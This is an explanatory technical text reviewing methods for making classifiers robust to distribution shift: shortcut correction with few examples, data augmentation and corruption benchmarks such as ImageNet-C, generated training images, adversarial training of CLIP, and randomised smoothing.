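| Task and inputs | ERM | MOOSA | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| Kitchen actions, video, sound and motion | 63.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| Humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
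| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

MOOSA trains the model on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. It beat ERM by a modest 1.0 to 8.3 points in all ten multi-source comparisons, including five not in the table. Other rankings changed between comparisons. MBCD was the best method for kitchen actions with video and sound but came last for motor faults, slightly behind ERM.

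None of these methods came close to solving the problem. On motor faults, a model trained on data from the new source reached 99.9%, 22 points above MOOSA. These specialised methods also mainly change how a model combines its inputs, so their results don't show whether balancing or group DRO would help on the same tasks. Tuned ERM is still the baseline for a new project, and a method that beat it on one task still needs to be compared with it on another.

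### Correcting a shortcut with eight examples

Delzer and Bender tested corrections under much harsher conditions than those in the original papers. For most datasets, they used only 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. The rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images each. In the symmetric versions, the misleading cue matched the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, only one of the four groups was rare. Another dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions and had 93 training images in its smallest group.

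They first trained a network with ERM and then applied each correction to it. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested three methods that use explanations of the model's behaviour. The most successful was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the model relied on something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

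| Worst-group test accuracy | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling faces with a watermark, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tumour slides, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Tumour slides, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
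| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average of all nine datasets | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 63.4% |

The photographs of blond hair come from CelebA, where group DRO had reached 88.9% with 1,387 images in the smallest group. With only eight images in that group, it barely improved on the uncorrected model. The networks also differed. Sagawa and colleagues adapted a larger, pre-trained network, while Delzer and Bender trained a smaller one from random weights.

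DFR often failed because the network already classified all 32 balanced images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed almost nothing. On the follicles, the network started with 81.6% accuracy on the balanced images, which left errors to learn from, and DFR did well.

The comparison is not neutral. DFR had no unseen images, although its inventors recommend them, and group DRO started from a network that had already fitted its training data instead of training one from scratch. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD. In the experiments, a second model trained on balanced data replaced the human expert as CFKD's teacher, so CFKD had access to judgements that the other methods lacked. CFKD generated four altered images for each original, so an expert would have had to judge about 4,000 images, whereas group DRO needs group labels for only the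 1,000 originals.

Having few validation images affected every method that used group labels. When a group has only two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half of the time gets both images right 25% of the time, so a search over many settings will probably find some that look perfect by luck. In one case on the follicles, the team used validation to choose a model that averaged 76.6% accuracy over the four groups, when another with nearly the same settings would have reached 81.1%. The problem gets worse when there are more settings to choose from, which may be why group DRO, which has few, gave fairly steady results.

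With so few examples, collecting 50 more images of the rare group may well be a better use of effort than trying another correction. The new images would improve both training and the choice of model.

### Working without group labels

The methods differ in how much someone has to label beyond the ordinary class labels.

| Method | Extra information for training |
|---|---|
| Undersampling or importance weights | The group of every training example |
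| Group DRO | The group of every training example |
| DFR | The group of each example in a small balanced set |
| IRM | The environment of every training example |
| Just Train Twice | None |
| CFKD | An expert's judgement of altered images |

Group labels in the validation set are useful for all of them.

Some group labels require no extra annotation because hospital, device and date are often already in the records. These were enough to define every group in the X-ray experiments. Additional experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO still works when the groups only roughly match the real problem. A team without such records can still use worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop training, as in the earlier comparison of stopping rules.

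Just Train Twice, another method that Delzer and Bender describe, uses a model's mistakes to estimate which examples belong to rare groups. It trains a deliberately weak model, gives more weight to the examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a final model on the reweighted data. In the cats and dogs example, a model that relies on the setting gets 10% of the training photographs wrong, all of them outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Counting each of these photographs nine times would balance the data exactly, without anyone labelling the settings.

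Wrong class labels spoil this approach because they also look like mistakes by the weak model. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the weak model's prediction differs from the label on 14% of photographs, and about a third of those are simply mislabelled. Counting the mislabelled photographs nine times trains the final model to reproduce the labelling errors. Someone should therefore check the apparent mistakes before giving them more weight.

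Software such as spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) can also search for groups. It maps the pixels behind each prediction and clusters similar maps, in the hope that predictions based on a shortcut will end up together. Delzer and Bender found that it worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. For photographs of faces with watermarks of varying strength, only 20% of the images it put in one of the rare groups belonged there, and for gender in the photographs of blond hair, it found no usable groups. Even when it worked, a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand.

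Labelling a sample by hand is more reliable if the team has some idea of what shortcut the model uses. When each rare group makes up 1% of the data, a person has to look at about 5,000 random images to find 50 examples of each. Looking only at the model's mistakes is much faster, because a shortcut concentrates mistakes in the rare groups. Examples found this way are useful for retraining, but not for measuring worst-group accuracy, because they include only images the model got wrong.

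## Augmenting training data with corruptions and variations

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of existing examples, usually with their original labels. For example, if a team has no foggy photographs to give more weight to, it can add artificial fog to its clear ones.

### What augmentation assumes

Keeping the label after an alteration t assumes that

p(y | t(x)) = p(y | x)

An alteration to a training example must not change the correct answer. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, note that alterations that meet this condition are relatively easy to find for images. But which ones work depends on the task. For example, flipping a 6 both vertically and horizontally turns it into a 9, although a picture of a cat can be mirrored and still show a cat.

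Suppose a training set has equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and a team flips each image this way with probability q without changing its label. A fraction q of the images that now look like a 6 are flipped 9s, still labeled "9". At q = 0.5, the labels are unrelated to which digit an image looks like. At q = 0.1, a model can still learn the right rule, but a tenth of its labels are wrong. Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that fitting wrong labels can make a model less robust.

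Randomly recolouring images of skin lesions leaves the diagnosis correct but teaches the model to ignore colour, which dermatologists use to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. If shape alone allows 80% accuracy and shape with colour allows 88% (invented numbers), the augmented model will stay near 80% however much data it gets. Slight colour changes may still help if clinics' cameras differ.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, found that random colour changes lowered accuracy on the tumour slides of Camelyon17 but were essential on two sets of synthetic images in which colour was unrelated to the label.

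### Typing errors, paraphrases and counterfactual edits

For text, a team can swap neighbouring letters or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A review that says "I loved this flim" is still positive. But a single wrong letter can turn "not" into "now", and a missing zero changes a dose, so it makes sense to leave negations and numbers unchanged.

Paraphrases can change the meaning more subtly. "The film was not bad" is an acceptable paraphrase of "The film was good" if the labels are only positive and negative, but probably not if the model has to predict a star rating.

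Counterfactual edits change an example's label on purpose while changing as few words as possible. For example, an editor turns "The plot is gripping" into "The plot is tedious" and changes the label from positive to negative. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain the word "horror" are negative, so a model could treat the word itself as a sign of a negative review. If the editor adds an opposite version of every review and leaves "horror" in place, 50% of the reviews containing it will be negative. The same holds for every other word the editor leaves alone, including misleading words nobody had noticed.

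Editing a review to reverse its label can also remove genuine evidence. If a review calls a film "gripping and moving" and the editor replaces only "gripping", then "moving" appears once under each label, and the model learns less from "moving" than it should. The editor therefore has to change everything that bears on the label, which takes longer and makes the edits larger.

Scher and Trügler use "counterfactual" in another sense, to mean the input most similar to the original that changes a trained model's prediction. The true label may be unchanged, in which case the new prediction is wrong. Adding that input to the training data with the new prediction as its label would then reinforce the mistake.

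### The ImageNet-C test

Most of the evidence on augmentation comes from images, and much of it from one test, ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this test, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images.

| Category | Corruptions | Some of the causes they imitate |
|---|---|---|
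| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | Enlarging a small image, compression |

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation set at five severities each, which makes 75 corrupted versions. Some corruptions also vary from image to image, so no two photographs have the same fog. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

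Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test's 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. Researchers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise. The test is meant to measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, and earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur did not protect a network against other kinds.

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100% to 76.7%. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much corruption added to each network's clean error, they found that the newer networks were no more robust, and perhaps less so.

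High scores on ImageNet-C are weaker evidence of robustness than they were in 2019. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the huge image collections used to train newer models already contain noise, blur and compression. A high score may therefore show only that a model has seen such images before. They compared datasets using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the mean and spread of their features. The FID between LAION, a collection of images from the web, and ImageNet-C was about 40. It was about 70 between LAION and their own test, which has six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of smaller pictures. The best models still matched or beat the best human observers on the new test.

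The gains described next come from networks trained on mostly clean images, and the results no longer reflect current performance. The experiments are still useful because the researchers knew which corruptions were in each network's training data.

### Noise, random policies and mixed examples

The simplest augmentation adds random noise or blur to each training image. Random policies use a wider set of operations, such as rotation, shifting and colour changes. AutoAugment searches for the combinations that give the best accuracy on clean images, while RandAugment and TrivialAugment avoid most of that search by choosing operations at random.

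Mixup blends two training examples together with their labels:

new image = w · x₁ + (1 − w) · x₂

new label = w · y₁ + (1 − w) · y₂

Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat image and 30% dog image has the label "70% cat, 30% dog". CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Both methods assume that the correct label changes in proportion to the mixture.

Style transfer repaints photographs in another style, such as that of a painting. This randomizes surface textures, so the network has to rely more on the objects' shapes.

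A simulator can vary an entire scene, rendering the same street at noon, at night and in rain, with a pedestrian in any position. The label is certain because the software placed the pedestrian there. However, simulated scenes can lack realism, and Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* that the gap between synthetic and real data often causes major problems for models that did well in testing.

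### AugMix

Applying many operations in a row gives varied images, but they soon become unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, solve this by blending several short chains:

1. Choose three chains at random, each with one to three operations.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and blend the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the outcome with the original image, again using a random weight.

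Doing this twice gives two augmented versions of each image. The network then minimises

loss(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig, p_aug1, p_aug2)

where each p is the network's list of class probabilities for one version. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much the three lists disagree. With M as their average,

JS = ⅓ · [KL(p_orig, M) + KL(p_aug1, M) + KL(p_aug2, M)]

KL(p, M) = p₁ · ln(p₁/M₁) + … + p_K · ln(p_K/M_K)

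Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original and on one augmented version, but 30% on the second augmented version. With two classes, the average prediction M is 70% and 30%. The three KL terms are 0.116, 0.116 and 0.339, and their mean, JS, is 0.19. JS would be zero if all three predictions agreed. The ordinary loss uses only the prediction on the original, but the penalty is still appropriate only if all three versions should have the same label.

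On CIFAR-10-C, a standard network had an error rate of 26.9%. Applying one random chain per image lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it further to 14.7%. Blending without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method, which uses both, gave 11.2%. The random chain alone therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the full method's gain.

More mixing is not always better. Applying AugMix on top of mixup raised the error rate from 11.2% to 13.3%. Averaged over four network designs, mixup alone lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 23.5%, while CutMix raised it to 30.3%.

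The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were as follows:

| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6% |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7% |
| Style transfer | 27.2% | 73.3% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4% |
| AugMix and style transfer | 25.2% | 64.9% |

Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations such as contrast and brightness from AugMix and AutoAugment because these operations overlap with the test corruptions. The size of the gain depends partly on the baseline, since Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% with the same clean error. Adding style transfer to AugMix lowered mCE by 3.5 points but raised the error on clean images by 2.8 points.

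### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

An image can be broken down into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as edges and grain. Yin, Lopes and colleagues use this decomposition in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) to explain why an augmentation can make a model more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others.

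Noise has a larger share of its energy in the high frequencies than natural images do, and blur mainly removes fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns, which fog alters.

Yin and colleagues compared six networks on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the results for four of them, including one whose input images first pass through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail.

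| Accuracy on | Standard | Noise training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The filtered network is good evidence for the explanation. It was trained without noise, yet it also improved on noise and blur and got worse on fog and contrast. Adversarial training also made performance on fog worse.

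Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but mean corruption error (mCE) fell only from 100% to 98%. mCE divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error. The standard network made few mistakes in fog, so each additional mistake there raised mCE sharply.

Low-frequency noise doesn't protect against fog in the same way, which shows that matching a corruption's frequencies isn't enough to imitate it. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency profile as the fog corruption, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images are concentrated in the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) describes the problem as one of destroying the statistics of natural images.

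### How similarity predicts the benefit

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer the more general explanation that augmentations help against corruptions that look similar to them. If so, excluding the test corruptions from training by name is not enough to make a test fair. For example, AugMix does not include motion blur, but it can blend shifted copies of an image, which looks like motion blur.

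To measure similarity, they took a network that had trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation, and used its last hidden layer, h, to turn images into lists of numbers. A transformation t then has the features

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

This records how the transformation changes an image as the network represents it, averaged over 100 images. The minimal sample distance (MSD) is the distance between a corruption and the nearest of 100,000 random samples a from an augmentation scheme:

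MSD = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Here the average covers 100 random versions c of the corruption.

They used the distance to the nearest sample rather than the average distance because a few similar training examples seem to be enough to keep error low. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it. The average distance rose steadily over the same range, so it would have predicted the error poorly.

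They then took nine basic operations, five geometric and four involving colour, and trained a network on each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6. Subsets with solarisation, which creates bright pixels, were closer to impulse noise and had lower error on it, but were no closer to motion blur. Subsets with sideways shifts showed the opposite pattern. MSD worked poorly for brightness, and for AutoAugment it did not predict the error on fog.

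If augmentations help on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and used the ten furthest from ImageNet-C to make a new benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They set the severities so that a network trained with default augmentation made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how any of the other augmentations performed.

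| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over default on C | Gain over default on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise that a second network learns to make difficult) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
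| DeepAugment (distortions inside an image-to-image network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths of its gain, while AugMix lost two fifths. The new corruptions aren't simply harder, since five other robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline.

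The averages also depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for default training. One of those two is a kind of noise that Mintun and colleagues consider conceptually similar to impulse noise, so their measure of distance is imperfect. Similarity also doesn't explain why style transfer lost much of its gain, since it looks unlike every corruption in ImageNet-C.

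Even so, I find the main result convincing, partly because an experiment by Yin and colleagues fits it. They trained networks on all but one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and tested them on the one left out. When that was impulse noise, accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for the standard network, probably because the training included other kinds of noise. When it was fog, accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for the standard network.

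Mintun and colleagues conclude that broad augmentation schemes are better when the future corruption is unknown, because they are more likely to produce something similar to it, and dissimilar operations do little harm. They also recommend holding out whole types of corruption for the final test. ImageNet-C has only 15 types, so a team that tunes its augmentation on all of them has none left for that test.

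### Augmentation compared with other methods

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets under three kinds of distribution shift other than corruptions.

| Shift | Training data | Methods that did best overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An irrelevant attribute goes with the label | Learned augmentation (CycleGAN) |
| Low-data drift | Some conditions are rare | Pre-training on ImageNet |
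| Unseen data | Some conditions are absent | Pre-training and standard augmentation |

CycleGAN is a generative model that learns to convert images from one condition to another. In the cats and dogs example, it could turn indoor cats into outdoor cats until the setting no longer predicted the animal. This requires knowing the setting of each training photograph, and the assumption that conversion preserves the label can still fail. If nearly all the outdoor photographs show dogs, CycleGAN might make a cat look more like a dog when it changes the setting to outdoors.

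Standard ImageNet augmentation, mainly random crops and flips, generally helped under all three shifts. RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment helped less consistently, though Wiles and colleagues tested AugMix without its consistency penalty. When the training set was small, hand-designed augmentations performed poorly, while pre-training and CycleGAN still helped.

Wiles and colleagues found that specialised domain generalisation algorithms rarely did much better than hand-designed augmentation. Their finding agrees with the DomainBed results, but they are more optimistic about progress over ERM because they also counted gains from augmentation and pre-training.

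Four of the six datasets consist of simple synthetic images or images of toys, and they dominate the overall results. On the two realistic datasets, different methods did best when tested on unseen data. For the tumour slides, the best methods were augmentation and DANN, which trains features that don't reveal an image's source. For the wildlife photographs, changing the network's design helped more than any augmentation. Wiles and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which method would work best. They advise starting with augmentations that imitate a real source of variation, and learning the augmentation from data if those don't help.

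### Training images from generative models

Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can now supply many training images. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) divides their use in classification into three kinds: adding generated images to an existing dataset, generating only the variations needed, and pre-training a model on a broad generated collection.

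In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues achieved the clearest recent gain against corruptions. They mixed real images with images from a pool of one million generated ones, and applied style transfer to some images of each kind. With TrivialAugment added, their networks reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.9% on the corrupted version of TinyImageNet, which they report as the best published results on those tests.

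They attribute this to generated images having good shapes but slightly wrong textures, which style transfer replaces. On CIFAR-100, applying style transfer to half of the generated images raised their FID from 3.3 to 13.1, meaning that they were further from the real images. But when generated images made up 70% of the training data, robustness was highest with style transfer applied to half of them, so choosing generated data by FID alone would have ruled out the better training set.

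The method worked well with TrivialAugment but not with some other augmentations. All three tests use small images, and they cover kinds of corruption on which rule-based augmentation had already made large gains. Generated images have been used for longer in adversarial training, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the improvement there as substantial.

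*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that generated images differ from real ones and contain artefacts, so training on them indiscriminately can harm generalisation. The usual remedies are to fine-tune the generator on the target data, start from real images, or write better prompts.

None of these remedies guarantees that the generated images cover the conditions that matter. A generator trained only on a hospital's own X-rays will mostly produce more X-rays like them. One with broader training could imitate another hospital's scanner, but someone has to request that scanner and check that the disease is still visible in the images. According to the survey, large generated collections are likewise limited by prompts, filtering and coverage, and no longer by the difficulty of producing enough images of each class.

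## Training against worst-case perturbations

Augmentation usually alters training examples at random, so it prepares a model for typical changes rather than the most harmful ones. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training example that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered example. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy), and there is little evidence that it helps against natural shift.

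### Why a model can withstand noise but not an attack

Suppose a linear classifier predicts "cat" when its weighted sum of d input values is positive, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To make a cat's score as low as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the same way, and the score falls by

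ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

With random signs, most of the changes cancel. The average effect is zero, and its standard deviation is

ε · √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

If all the weights have the same size, the worst change is √d times as large as a typical random one. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the ratio is 388. With weights of size 0.001 and an ε of 1/255 (one step on the usual brightness scale), the attacker lowers the score by 0.59, while random signs typically move it by 0.0015. The attacker can therefore cause a cat image with a score of 0.5 to be misclassified, which random noise of the same size would not do.

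Neural networks show a similar contrast, although they aren't linear. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a 2021 model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers (features) and gives matching pairs similar lists. They removed fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how much CLIP's features changed. Photographs with random noise of up to 4/255 behaved almost like clean ones. The features of attacked photographs changed sharply, even when the attack could change each pixel value by only 1/255.

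### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) · [max loss(f(x₁ + δ₁), y₁) + … + max loss(f(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ)]

where each maximum covers all changes δ within the limit ε. Training alternates between an inner loop, which finds the changes, and an outer loop, which adjusts the model.

The inner loop keeps the model fixed. For images, it usually runs projected gradient descent (PGD):

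1. Start from the original image or a small random change to it.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each input value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.

The outer loop then keeps the changes fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the altered examples. With ten inner steps, each update needs roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. The inner loop only approximates the true maximum, because the strongest known attacks are too slow to run at every training step.

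Text is discrete, so the inner loop can't take small steps and has to try out edits instead. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder this way. Their search puts a space at 50 random positions in a sentence, keeps the position with the highest loss, and then tries 50 random characters there. They tested the encoder on sorting news articles by topic, against an attacker who could change one character. Training on the searched-for edits raised accuracy under attack by 18.7 points, to about 63%, while training on random edits raised it by 9.9 points, about half as much.

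Like augmentation, adversarial training assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. A search for worst-case edits is more likely to break this assumption than random editing, because turning one word into another is an effective way to raise the loss. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such edits in training, CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, because CLIP uses the text encoder to encode the class names. They therefore banned edits that create new English words, which preserved most of the image accuracy.

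### The cost in clean accuracy

Training against worst-case perturbations can lower a model's accuracy on unaltered data even if every altered example has the right label. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using one strong feature and 1,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the correct class (+ for cats, − for dogs) in 90% of images. The weak features average +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum gives the correct class 99.9% of the time, because the small signals add up while the random variation mostly cancels.

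An attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can shift the cats' average from +0.1 to −0.1, which reduces the accuracy of the sum to 0.1%. The strong feature is still 90% accurate because a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. A model trained against this attacker will rely on the strong feature and lose ten points of clean accuracy.

Nie and colleagues measured this trade-off for CLIP, which classifies a photograph by choosing the closest of several captions, such as "a photo of a cat", and so needs no training on the categories in question. They ran a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 1/255 on a small version, ViT-B/32, and on two copies adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, one with TeCoA and the other with FARE. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

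| Test datasets | Standard CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (six datasets) | 76.7%, 4.0% | 60.3%, 58.9% | 59.6%, 58.4% |
| Pets, flowers, food and cars (four) | 71.8%, 0.3% | 35.1%, 32.4% | 52.6%, 48.3% |
| Scenes (two) | 38.8%, 0.4% | 17.2%, 17.8% | 23.2%, 22.3% |
| Special domains, such as satellite images (four) | 35.9%, 6.6% | 25.1%, 25.6% | 27.7%, 28.0% |

TeCoA trains CLIP to match attacked ImageNet photographs with their class names. On general objects, it lost 16 points of clean accuracy and gained 55 points under attack. On pets, flowers, food and cars, it lost half of its clean accuracy. Its training objective uses only the ImageNet class names, so nothing in it preserves details that aren't needed to tell those classes apart. FARE uses no labels and trains the image encoder to give an attacked photograph the same features that the original CLIP gave the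 clean one. This probably explains why FARE did better on the finer categories.

The accuracy scores under attack are probably too high. TeCoA's accuracy on scenes was higher under attack than on clean images, which should almost never happen if the images were altered to harm TeCoA as much as possible. The evaluation may have altered the images to fool standard CLIP, then reused them to test the fine-tuned copies.

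The results of Abad Rocamora and colleagues support this suspicion. They tested a larger CLIP with a FARE image encoder on ImageNet, and a stronger attack with a limit of 2/255 cut its accuracy by 27 points, from 74.7% to 47.6%. In one of the tests by Nie and colleagues, a FARE model lost only about two points on ImageNet at 4/255, twice that limit. The difference in model size seems unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. The 58.9% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on TeCoA's accuracy against a determined attacker.

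Larger models may lose less clean accuracy. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, FARE lowered clean ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.0 points on three large versions of CLIP. But ImageNet is a favourable test. Nie and colleagues found that FARE lowered a large CLIP's accuracy by 8 points on general objects and by 20 on pets, flowers, food and cars.

One proposed defence avoids the drawbacks of adversarial training by leaving the model unchanged and repairing suspicious images. If blurring an image changes its CLIP features too much, the method adjusts the image in three steps to move its features towards those of the blurred version. With this defence, a small CLIP model scored 76.1% on clean images of general objects and 50.9% under attack.

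This defence may be weaker than it looks. In several tests, accuracy was higher under attack than on clean images, which the researchers attribute to clues that the attack leaves about the correct class. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to avoid leaving those clues. An attack that changed the colours of the whole image, which blurring doesn't undo, reduced ImageNet accuracy from 62.5% to 3.7%.

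### Randomised smoothing

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing instead offers a proof of robustness to perturbations up to a certain size. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the model predicts most often.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, and p the probability that the model predicts the leading class on a noisy copy. If there is only one rival class, no change shorter than

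R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority prediction. Length here is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.32. If there are several rivals and the strongest has probability q, the radius is σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. Suppose the model predicts "cat" in a region that contains 90% of the cloud. An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud, and some of it leaves the region. The cloud leaves fastest if the region has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For the region to contain 90% of the cloud, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. After a move of length r, the share still inside is

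Φ(1.28 − r/σ)

This reaches 50% when r = 0.32. A region of any other shape still contains at least as much of the cloud, so "cat" remains the majority label up to that distance.

In practice, a team has to estimate p from a sample. If the model predicts "cat" on all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. Each certified prediction takes 1,000 runs of the model. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

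These radii are small for large images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives a change of length 1.52, almost five times the radius of 0.32, so the certificate would not cover the full range of changes allowed in the CLIP comparison.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. A model that labels every image a cat has p = 1 and an unlimited radius. Fog and rotation usually change an image by far more than the radius, and a scan from a new hospital isn't an altered copy of an earlier image. The team can compute a radius for the new scan, but this only guarantees the same prediction, right or wrong, for other images very close to it.

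### Harmless changes that a size limit excludes

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that a limit large enough to cover changes such as blur would also admit changes that alter the correct label. They alter a photograph of rose hips in four separate ways, each with a maximum change of 240/255 in any pixel value. With noise, motion blur or stronger colours, the picture still shows rose hips. The fourth change moves the picture towards another class until it shows something else. A limit that admits the blur also admits this change, so a model whose prediction stays the same throughout the limit must label the new object a rose hip.

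They propose to measure the direction of a change as well as its size. Let z be a training image from another class, and u the direction from the original image x to z. The threat of a change δ is the largest value, over a set of such images, of

max(δ · u, 0) / (½ · distance from x to z)

Here δ · u is how far the change goes in the direction of z. Moving a quarter of the way to z gives a threat of 0.5, and moving halfway gives 1. Even strong random noise has a low threat because it is nearly at right angles to all of these directions.

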